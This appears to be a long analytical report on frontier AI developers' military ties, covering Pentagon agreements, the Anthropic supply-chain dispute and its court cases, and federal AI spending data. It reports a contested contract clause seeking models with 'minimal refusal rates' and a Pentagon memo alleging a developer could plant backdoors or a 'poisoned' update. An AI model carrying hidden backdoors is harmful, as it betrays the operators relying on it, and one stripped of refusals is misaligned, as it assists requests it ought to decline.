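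The weight of military work in the overall score is unknown because the Future of Life Institute lets reviewers decide how much each indicator counts. It could range from zero, if a reviewer ignored it, to a sixth (about 17%), if a reviewer based the whole domain grade on it. The reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, so there is no sign that it affected the grades of the other eight companies.

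The panel criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", but one reviewer praised the company's firm limits on domestic surveillance, and Anthropic still got a B-, the best grade in the domain. The Minab strike appears under two indicators, military use and major safety incidents, so a reviewer could have counted it twice.

Reviewers had little guidance on what a good record would look like. The indicator combines how much military work a company does with how well it governs that work, and a company can look good on one and bad on the other. Anthropic has a long list of engagements and clear limits, whereas DeepSeek acknowledges no military work and has published no limits on it. The institute's grading scale for the domain refers to safety failures, resistance to attacks and serious harms, but doesn't specify whether supplying an army is itself a harm. The reviewers may well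 disagree about that.

The entries are more useful than the grades for anyone interested in military ties. Readers who think defence work is legitimate and readers who oppose it can both use a list of dated contracts, but neither group can learn much about those contracts from Anthropic's B-.

### A tracker organised by country

The *Global Military AI Tracker* is organised by customer country. It covers military AI activity in 73 countries, but not the United States or China. For each country, it has columns for partnerships with developers of general-purpose models, suppliers of specialised military AI, domestic programmes and official strategies. It was last updated on June 9, 2026.

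The tracker could fill a gap, since most of the Index's entries on American companies concern the Pentagon. Mistral's agreements with France, Singapore and Luxembourg would all qualify under the tracker's definitions. But because the tracker leaves out the two largest AI powers, it cannot be used to count all of a developer's military ties.

The tracker's definition of a partnership is also broad. It includes models that a military has deployed or contracted for, and those "credibly positioned for use" by armed forces, intelligence services or defence contractors. Meta's decision to open Llama to South Korea might count as a partnership even if the country's military never used the model. Such an offer would not be enough for a "yes" under the 2020 survey's rule.

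The tracker lists documented military AI activity in all 73 of its countries, partly because of how the compilers chose them. They included countries with large armed forces or defence budgets and countries that researchers classify as middle powers, and added any other country with documented activity. Countries in that last group count as active by definition. The tracker also counts some drone programmes, with a caution in the details where there is no other evidence of AI. It lists an official policy for 54 of the 73 countries (74%), counting general national AI strategies that have security implications.

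A bigger problem is that the site does not name the person or organisation that runs it. It cites reputable sources for its background figures, such as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for military budgets, and takes its deals from press releases, government announcements, defence journalism and think-tank research. However, readers will find it hard to assess an anonymous compiler's judgement of what is "credibly positioned", and they cannot tell whether the compiler has a commercial or political interest in the result. Until someone takes responsibility for the tracker, it is best used to find deals that can be checked in the original announcements, not as a source of established totals.

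MacKenzie's *ARI releases new map tool to track global AI defense policies* describes a similar project by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Its map compares military AI policies in 45 countries, covering rules on procurement, ethics, safety and the ability of allied systems to work together, and the group plans to update it every quarter. The map would help a researcher find out what a government requires of its suppliers, but not which developers those suppliers are.

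## Contracts between the Pentagon and four AI developers

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each have a $200 million ceiling, but the amount actually committed can be far below that. At the end of March 2026, the public record showed only about $2 million committed under OpenAI's agreement. Contract papers and court filings reveal much more about these deals than the announcements did, but the government has blacked out the section of OpenAI's contract on oversight.

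### Ceilings, commitments and payments

The Pentagon's notices describe its deals with OpenAI and Anthropic as prototype other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that such an agreement is legally binding but exempt from some of the rules for ordinary contracts, which makes it a flexible way to fund research and prototypes. These agreements are also harder to track because, according to Jack Poulson, who covers military technology deals in a newsletter, they do not have to appear on USASpending.gov, the government's spending website. The Trump administration has also been phasing out anonymous access to the main public database of military AI contracts.

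The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may pay under an agreement. "Obligated" money is the part it has legally committed so far, and actual payments may be lower still. The figures below come from Pentagon notices, most of them reproduced by HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract records.

| Recipient | Agreement number | Announced | Ceiling | Committed at award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
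| OpenAI Public Sector | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | June 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | July 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| AIQ Phase | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | July 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |

For these three agreements together, the Pentagon committed about $6 million at the outset, or 1% of the $600 million ceiling.

AIQ Phase is not one of the four developers that the Pentagon named. EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) reproduces the notice without connecting it to any of them. AIQ Phase is most likely a name that xAI uses for contracting, since OpenAI and Anthropic have their own entries and Google sells to the government through Google Public Sector. If that inference is right, someone searching the records for "xAI" could find nothing.

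When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award, Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that the initial commitment was small. Others did not distinguish this sum from the full award. CDO Magazine (2025), for example, reported that the Pentagon was "providing the companies with $200 million each".

Copying a figure from a database can also understate an agreement's ceiling. HigherGov lists the "potential award" for OpenAI's agreement as $1,999,999 and calls it 100% funded, although the Pentagon's notice on the same page gives a value of $200 million, about 100 times as much.

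The record was last modified on March 31, 2026, more than nine months after the award. By then the Pentagon had expanded the work and extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, but the committed total was still $2.0 million. The Pentagon may be paying OpenAI through other contracts, so this figure may not include all of the company's defence income.

One such contract is public. In October 2025, US Cyber Command gave OpenAI a one-year agreement for "AI platform training" and committed the full $3.5 million, according to HigherGov. That is more than the recorded commitment under the $200 million agreement, so ranking defence ties by contract ceiling would put the two deals in the wrong order.

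### What the announcements told the public

When CDAO announced the four awards on July 14, 2025, it said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out multi-step tasks. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) notes that the announcement did not specify the missions and lists areas where the Pentagon had previously expressed interest, including intelligence analysis and logistics.

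The companies described the contracts selectively. OpenAI (2025) emphasised cyber defence and administrative work, such as improving health care for service members and making sense of purchasing data. It added that all uses had to follow its policies. The Pentagon's notice for the same agreement referred to "both warfighting and enterprise domains". The two descriptions are compatible, but OpenAI's gave readers little reason to expect work on warfighting.

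Anthropic announced a two-year prototype agreement and mentioned its Claude Gov models. xAI promoted its new government products as "Grok for Government", according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). Google said it would help the department use AI agents "across enterprise systems", a phrase too broad to identify specific uses.

The military was already using commercial models before the awards, and CDAO's announcement listed several existing platforms that gave staff access to them. The new agreements involved the developers in adapting their models.

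### One OpenAI agreement, counted twice

The AI Safety Index lists two awards to OpenAI, from June and July 2025. If they were separate, OpenAI's ceiling would be $400 million and the combined ceiling for the four companies would be $1 billion.

The Pentagon's notice and OpenAI's announcement, both from June 16, appear to describe the same agreement. The notice lists an agreement number ending in 0012, CDAO as the contracting office and a value of $200 million. OpenAI announced a pilot with the same office and the same ceiling. The next day, DefenseScoop reported that a CDAO official expected more "frontier AI" partnerships with other companies. Anthropic and AIQ Phase then received agreements in July with nearby numbers and almost identical wording.

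CDAO's July announcement probably caused the confusion. It presented awards to all four companies as that day's news, without giving agreement numbers or mentioning that OpenAI's award was a month old. The announcement is best read as introducing the four companies as a group, with OpenAI's existing award included. These records contain no July agreement number for OpenAI, and the later contract papers also refer to one prototype deal worth up to $200 million over two years.

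The correct combined ceiling is therefore $800 million. Biometric Update's *Pentagon invests $1 billion in commercial AI for national security missions* gives the total as "nearly $800 million" in its text. The headline figure may come from counting OpenAI twice, which would produce exactly $1 billion, or from rounding up. The Pentagon had not invested either amount.

Recording agreement numbers is the simplest way to guard against this error. It would also keep the Cyber Command agreement, which is separate, from being counted as part of the larger one.

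### What the contract papers add

In the documents that The Intercept obtained, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four agreements also provide for a two-way exchange of information.

The Pentagon may give the companies test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to brief officials, in classified and unclassified settings, on how adversaries use AI, and to lead seminars on responsible AI.

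Engineers and policy experts from all four companies are to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk or play through a simulated crisis. The contracts also provide for "risk forecasting", where the companies predict what could go wrong with their next models. The stated reason is that developers can see new capabilities coming earlier than the military can, and their forecasts could help it avoid surprises.

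Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She prefers independent assessments, and thinks companies' forecasts have so far favoured speculative dangers that suit their interests. Her objection is strongest if the Pentagon has no other source of advice. A developer's forecast is still useful as one input, since outsiders usually know less about an unreleased model.

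Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge who studies AI and conflict, saw the papers as evidence that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the military on surveillance, targeting and killing. The contract language quoted by The Intercept refers more broadly to refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", which could include targeting but does not establish that any company worked on it. The evidence better supports Goodfriend's argument that the companies were much more closely involved than the public knew.

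An amendment dated February 27, 2026 expanded OpenAI's involvement. It provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help government staff set up and use the system. They "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. This is hard to describe as an ordinary software sale. But the clause only permits deployments, and does not show how many engineers went or what they did.

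### "Minimal refusal rates"

The most contested passage in the papers concerns how often OpenAI's models may refuse a request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an amended contract, labelled P00003, includes a clause requesting a version of the models with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted the expanded contract, P00003, that day.

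OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the clause was part of the deal. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the released document appeared to be an earlier draft. He said the company had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had removed it before signing. Pentagon official Trevor Tiedeman suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the final contract.

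Several facts cast doubt on this explanation. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after Biddle contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

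Still, two versions with the same label could exist, and officials could have released the wrong one. The signed page of February 6 does not show which text OpenAI accepted. The full signed version would show this if the government released it without blacking out the relevant clause.

Either way, the Pentagon wanted the clause, and OpenAI says the department proposed it. One ordinary explanation is that a model trained for the public may refuse legitimate government work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But a model that rarely refuses might also help with requests it should turn down. The blacked-out text around the clause makes it impossible to tell whether the Pentagon proposed any exceptions.

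### How the Anthropic dispute unfolded

The best public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It describes emails, meetings and internal memos that neither side had announced.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than its commercial terms. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two bans.

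Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also objected to the use of Claude in weapons without human control, because it did not think Claude was yet reliable enough for lethal tasks, given the harm a mistake could cause.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

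The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The formal determination is dated March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day.

OpenAI reached its own deal for classified networks on the day of the deadline. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman told staff that afternoon an agreement was emerging and that the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack". He announced the deal a few hours later and afterwards called it "definitely rushed". xAI and Google also reached agreements for classified work.

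OpenAI says its signed agreement bans the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sound much like the ones it rejected from Anthropic. The difference may lie in the wording or in who enforces the limits. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge because his company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the work.

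### The government's case

The Pentagon's main argument was that private companies should not control military decisions. Hegseth wanted full access to Claude for every lawful purpose and said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. On this view, a company's terms should not restrict the armed forces more than the law does.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the security case in a four-page memo on March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The Pentagon would depend on a "black box" controlled by a company it regarded as hostile.

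According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation, even though the existing terms allowed that use. A commander could reasonably worry about a supplier that might object in the middle of a war. Michael also accused Anthropic of exploiting the private negotiations for publicity.

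In court, the government moved away from the claim that Anthropic could shut off or alter a model already in use. It argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. That risk is more plausible because the military would want new models as the technology improved, and each one would have to come from Anthropic.

The judges who heard the case in Washington took the general problem of unpredictability seriously. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

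### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that it could not do what the memo described. After delivering a model, the company cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see the military's prompts. Installed models do not change on their own, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it for use. The two limits were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

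The company also relied on the Pentagon's behaviour. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the usage limits were in force, and had recorded no supply chain concern about the company before March 2. By threatening to use the Defense Production Act, Hegseth treated Claude as essential to national security, which is difficult to reconcile with calling it a threat. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

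Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish the company for disagreeing in public. The company estimated that the government's measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they took full effect.

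### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | March 26: for Anthropic | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
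| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the main reason left for the designation was the government's distrust of Anthropic.

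Lin accepted some of Anthropic's arguments but rejected its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers. She also ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She stressed that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier, but in her view it could not ban Anthropic from unrelated business as a penalty for criticism.

A month later, the Washington court reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story published in the New York Post, quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models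 shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Both results can stand legally because the laws differ. The judges' readings of the facts are harder to reconcile. Lin saw the security case as a pretext, while the Washington majority saw a defence secretary making a judgement within his authority. The appeals court had already said in April, when it refused to suspend the designation, that it was reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

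The majority's concern about a sudden shutdown also conflates contractual limits with refusals trained into a model. A trained refusal can make software stop, but a contractual limit does not. Testing could catch some of these refusals but probably not all, so the operational worry is reasonable even if there was little basis for fearing deliberate sabotage. The same worry would apply to OpenAI's models, and may be why the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals from them.

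On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad intent, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse expects the court to grant the request because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

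For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures, including the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. A database entry that reads only "designated a supply chain risk" or "designation overturned" would therefore be wrong. The Intercept's September 8 article on the contracts uses the second description, which was incomplete at the time and became more misleading after the Washington ruling.

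It is less clear what happened to Anthropic's original agreement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts after the designation. But government lawyers in San Francisco argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and Lin attributed this to her temporary order from March.

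### What the government has kept hidden

The "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 amendment is entirely blacked out. It might explain who checks how the military uses the models and whether OpenAI can do anything if it finds a breach. Without it, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI's limits are stronger or weaker than those Anthropic wanted.

The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that the two companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet produced their contracts for classified networks, only OpenAI's.

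The redacted product descriptions leave a similar gap, since a reader can see that the work grew after July 2025 but not what the military added. Even an unredacted contract would list duties but not show whether the companies carried them out. To learn whether a risk forecast changed a military decision, for instance, a researcher would need the forecast and the Pentagon's response to it.

Court filings have filled some of these gaps for Anthropic. They revealed that its terms permitted offensive cyber operations and that it could not monitor compliance with its two limits, neither of which appeared in its July 2025 announcement. No comparable public record exists for Google, OpenAI or xAI, since none of them has fought the Pentagon in court over its terms. Anthropic's military work is therefore easier to scrutinise, but the larger record is not evidence of a closer relationship with the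 Pentagon.

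## Public spending data and military research grants

The agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are a small part of the Pentagon's spending on AI. Analysts estimate the total from budget documents and contract databases, and their results depend heavily on method. In May 2026, researchers writing for Brookings, a Washington think tank, counted $7.2 billion that federal agencies had committed to AI contracts, which could eventually be worth $91.8 billion.

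### Finding AI in a defence budget

Much military AI is part of something else, such as a drone, a headset or software that predicts when an engine needs repair, so spending on it is hard to measure. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, give the example of the Pentagon's 2026 budget request, which included $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems". That figure covers whole drones and weapons, not only their AI, and it leaves out AI for maintenance, supply and office work.

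The budget categories also change. Toh and Ayoub list AI requests of $927 million for 2020 and $1.8 billion for 2025, but no comparable figure for 2026. Their autonomy figures cover only 2020, 2021 and 2026, so the two series don't overlap enough to show a trend.

In 2020, Konaev and colleagues searched for two lists of keywords in the budget books that the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marines and DARPA use to justify their research plans to Congress. The books divide research into large "program elements", each made up of projects, which in turn consist of smaller components. The team searched the descriptions at all three levels.

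| Level | Total in the 2020 budget | Matched autonomy keywords | Matched AI keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program elements | 143 | 44 | 13 |
| Projects | 674 | 201 | 62 |
| Components | 2,312 | 789 | 287 |

The results depend heavily on the search terms. The autonomy list includes "algorithm", "automatic" and "predictive", which could match a lot of ordinary engineering. Konaev and colleagues also warn that managers may mention AI in a description because it is fashionable, even if the programme involves little of it. The lists are now dated and have no entry for "language model", so repeating the search could miss some of frontier developers' work.

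Spending estimates also depend on which budget level is added up. Adding up whole program elements overstates the spending, because an element that matches a keyword also funds unrelated research. Adding up components probably understates it, because some projects' published costs aren't that detailed. Konaev and colleagues therefore gave several estimates and recommended treating them more as a guide to priorities than as a measure of spending. In every estimate, more than two-thirds of the AI research money was also for autonomy, so research on other kinds of AI received relatively little.

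### Brookings' count of AI contracts

Contract records show what the Pentagon has agreed to buy, rather than what it plans to spend in its budgets. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* is the third round of a study in which researchers search federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and sort the matches by agency, supplier, contract type and industry code.

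The industry codes are too broad to identify AI contracts on their own. Two of them, for information and for professional, scientific and technical services, cover 98% of the AI spending in the 2026 round, but they also cover a lot of work unrelated to AI.

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2016 to January 2022 | January 2022 to September 2023 | September 2023 to March 2026 |
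| Contracts | 472 | 489 | 1,743 |
| Money committed | $261 million | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value | $355 million | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |
| Committed as a share of potential | 74% | 15% | 8% |

*Federal AI Spending in 2026*, Dawson, Denford and Desouza's summary of their own study, reports that committed money rose by 966% and potential value by 1,912% between the last two rounds. However, the second round covers about 20 months and the third about 30. If the dollar totals cover the same periods as the contract counts, committed money per month rose about sevenfold, compared with almost elevenfold for the raw totals.

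The last row of the table shows that agencies are signing contracts with much more room to grow in value. They may never spend most of the $91.8 billion.

The Pentagon held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts, or 76%, and $90.7 billion of the potential value, or 98.9%. Dawson and colleagues describe all the other agencies as "a rounding error". This is fair for potential value but less so for contract numbers, since civilian agencies held about one in four. The Pentagon was already dominant in the first round, with 53% of contracts and 87% of value within the main industry category, according to Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*.

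Some of the published comparisons contain errors, even those by the people who compiled the data. Dawson and colleagues report that the Pentagon's potential value grew by 1,605% from 2024, which implies a starting point of about $5.3 billion, more than the $4.6 billion they give for the whole government. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) gives the potential value from the first round, $355 million, as the committed money for 2024.

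Deltek, a company that sells market data to contractors, used a different method from Brookings. Its report, *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, found $5.6 billion in federal AI commitments over three fiscal years, 72% of it for defence. That is between four and five times as much per month as Brookings found in its second round, which falls within the same three years. Deltek's total includes large task orders (individual jobs under a broader contract), whose descriptions may not always mention AI.

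A keyword search can also miss AI that the buyer never requested. Suppliers sometimes provide such AI, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). A search can overstate AI spending too, because it may count the full value of a contract that mentions AI once.

### What a ceiling hides

The Brennan Center's report lists committed money and ceilings for individual awards, which shows how little one reveals about the other.

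| Award | Committed | Ceiling | Share committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir: software for the whole Army (2025) | $71 million | $10 billion | 0.7% |
| Palantir: Maven Smart System (2024) | $293 million | $1.275 billion | 23% |
| Palantir: Army Vantage data platform (2019) | $550 million | $571 million | 96% |
| Anduril: soldiers' headsets (2025) | $139 million | $22 billion | 0.6% |
| Anduril: defence against drones (2022) | $906 million | $968 million | 94% |

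If a contract has used only a low percentage of its ceiling, it may just be new. But some contracts never come close to their ceilings. The Army's headset contract first went to Microsoft, and by 2023 the programme had cost about $1.5 billion without producing a headset that the Army wanted to keep.

Adding ceilings together can also count the same planned work twice, for example if a total includes both the $10 billion Army agreement and the 75 Palantir contracts it replaced. Toh and Ayoub estimate that AI-related programmes could cost more than $75 billion. Their examples include the $22 billion headset ceiling and $25 billion for Golden Dome, a missile shield that will use AI, but the Golden Dome money also has to pay for the rest of the shield. The estimate therefore better reflects the value of programmes that involve AI than the cost of the AI itself.

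News reports on Palantir use both contract ceilings and committed money. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) leads with the ceiling, while *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) uses committed money. In fiscal 2025, Palantir won $27 million in unclassified work under one simplified buying method, 40% of all the money committed that way.

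### How a developer disappears from the record

Contract databases list the company that the government pays. If that company uses someone else's model, the model's developer may not appear at all.

In June 2024, for example, the Army and the Pentagon's AI office awarded Palantir the Maven contract listed in the table (W911QX24D0012) to develop the Maven Smart System. Anthropic's Claude reportedly ran inside this targeting software. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* cites reports that the Pentagon used Claude "via its Palantir contract".

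The listing names Palantir as the contractor and Maven as the product, so a search for "Anthropic" would miss it. Any payment to Anthropic was a private transaction between companies, and an outsider can't tell whether it was a large part of the $293 million or almost nothing. An analyst could count the entire $1.275 billion ceiling as military AI and still record no sale by Anthropic, whose model Claude ran inside the system. Palantir has other contracts that cover Maven, so the link between Claude and this award is an inference.

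The AI developer can also change without the switch appearing in spending data, since the contractor, contract number and ceiling could all stay the same. In October 2026, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said of Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon that "It's already been replaced", according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. Sankar added that the switch had no operational impact, though Palantir has an interest in making it sound easy.

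Cloud providers create the same gap. If the military runs a model on a service bought through the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud programme, the records may list the purchase only as computing. *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, by the market research firm TBR, reports that OpenAI has added Amazon Web Services as a route for selling its models to defence agencies.

Sometimes a developer's link to military funding is less direct. Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles, led a successful entry in a $100 million Pentagon contest on drone swarms. Its team planned to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for machines. A list of winners could easily leave out OpenAI, even though it supplied part of the entry.

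Toh and Ayoub found that records of purchases through resellers do not consistently identify who made the technology. Records of awards to groups of companies that bid together also sometimes omit some of the members or how they divided the money. These groups receive about half of the Pentagon's other transaction agreements. Spending through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, so the gap in the records is probably growing.

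### Military money in universities

In 2022, basic and applied research together made up less than 10% of the Pentagon's research and development spending, and basic research received about a third as much as applied. Basic research funding still matters a great deal to some universities. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon. It is the home of ACT-R, one of the Navy-funded projects in the 2020 survey.

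Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the basic research money goes to AI. Konaev and colleagues found that three programmes accounted for about 80% of their estimate, but those programmes also funded research unrelated to AI, so the estimate was much too high.

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied what the Pentagon asks academics to do. They downloaded 46,175 calls for research proposals from the government's grants website and kept the 9,292 from the Pentagon. Of these, they kept only the PDFs, which left 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023.

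The researchers used software to find documents worth reading closely. They searched for particular terms with a search engine, and used a program that grouped nearly identical titles to identify calls that the Pentagon reissued every year. A statistical model sorted passages into 40 topics, based on which words tended to appear together. The researchers drew their conclusions from the close reading and did not try to count how many calls had military aims.

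The paper's main finding is that calls for "basic research" often describe military uses. A 2024 fellowship call invited "blue sky" research with no specific application in mind, but also required it to serve long-term national security needs. It suggested that brain research could help connect soldiers to AI agents. One of its aims was to train students for the defence workforce. An Army call for basic research on laser sensing mentioned artillery targeting. Another, on networks of battlefield devices, offered a route from basic to applied funding within the same programme.

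Widder and colleagues also followed three recurring programmes and found a pattern they named "one small problem". In a call for proposals, the funder praises recent progress in a military technology, then points to a remaining difficulty that needs more research, which justifies the next round of funding. After 2021, AI appeared more often in calls about other fields, as a necessary tool or even as the goal.

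"Basic Research, Lethal Effects: Military AI Research Funding as Enlistment" concludes that the Pentagon and academics enlist each other. Researchers learn to present their questions in terms of military needs, and the Pentagon adapts its plans to what researchers say is possible. The paper argues that calling research "basic" gives academics "moral wiggle room", because they can treat their work as separate from its use in war.

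Fitzgerald and colleagues, by contrast, saw most military grants to AGI projects as support for basic science. The Pentagon's definition of basic research, which refers to the pursuit of knowledge without specific products in mind, supports this view. So does Carnegie Mellon's policy, which lets researchers publish military-funded work without restriction unless the university makes an exception. A call for proposals is also only a request. An agency that has to justify its budget to Congress has good reason to mention the battlefield, and a scientist may add a paragraph on military relevance and then do the research they had always planned.

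The two views are partly compatible, because open research can still be useful to an army. Weapons designers, for example, can read a published paper on recognising vehicles in poor light. The main disagreement is about whether military money changes what academics study.

The calls for proposals alone cannot settle this, and Widder and colleagues acknowledge that a study of the contracts awarded would deepen their work. The best test would compare successful and rejected proposals to the same call, to see whether those with clearer military uses were more likely to win. Rejected proposals are rarely public, so a more practical test would compare what researchers published under military grants with what the same researchers published under civilian ones. If the topics were much the same, the military money probably paid for science that would have happened anyway. Researchers could also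 trace how often results moved into applied military programmes.

For now, there is good evidence of what the Pentagon hopes to get from academics and little evidence of how often it gets it.

### What the spending data show about frontier developers

Frontier developers are minor defence suppliers in the public data. Dawson and colleagues name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the dominant companies by value of federal AI contracts. None of them is a frontier developer. By the Brennan Center's count, Palantir earned $903 million from defence in fiscal 2025 and Anduril $912 million, compared with $76 billion for Lockheed Martin, the largest defence contractor. OpenAI and Anthropic each received an initial commitment of about $2 million under their prototype agreements.

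These figures are decent evidence that the American developers' direct military sales were still small in 2025. They are poor evidence of how much the armed forces used their models, because a model can be important to an operation and account for almost no recorded spending. Claude reached the military through other companies, and xAI offered Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents each.

Classified spending is the largest gap in public spending data. The National Security Agency and three other Pentagon intelligence agencies run AI programmes and may keep some or all of the costs secret. Contract databases leave out classified deals, and the Pentagon has removed some once-public contracts, including several for drone and satellite surveillance. As more frontier models move onto classified networks, public records will probably show a smaller share of what developers earn from the military.

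These studies cover only the United States, so they would not include Mistral's contract with the French armed forces or any Chinese military purchases from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. The Pentagon's $90.7 billion therefore cannot show whether the United States is outspending China on military AI. A fair comparison would need Chinese contract records, classified using the same definition of AI and the same distinction between contract ceilings and committed money.

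## Data on developers' money, staff, computing power and safety research

So far, developers' own accounts do not establish how much they earn from defence or spend on safety, although they should be a better guide to both where military spending records miss a developer. Epoch AI's database of AI companies has no field for government or defence income. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many people they employ on technical safety work, only Z.ai gave a number.

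### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI has expanded the database from seven companies to 11 since September 2025. It keeps each kind of data in its own table.

| Table | Records | What the records cover |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 11 | Type of business, founding date, valuation |
| Revenue reports | 74 | Revenue, often as a yearly rate |
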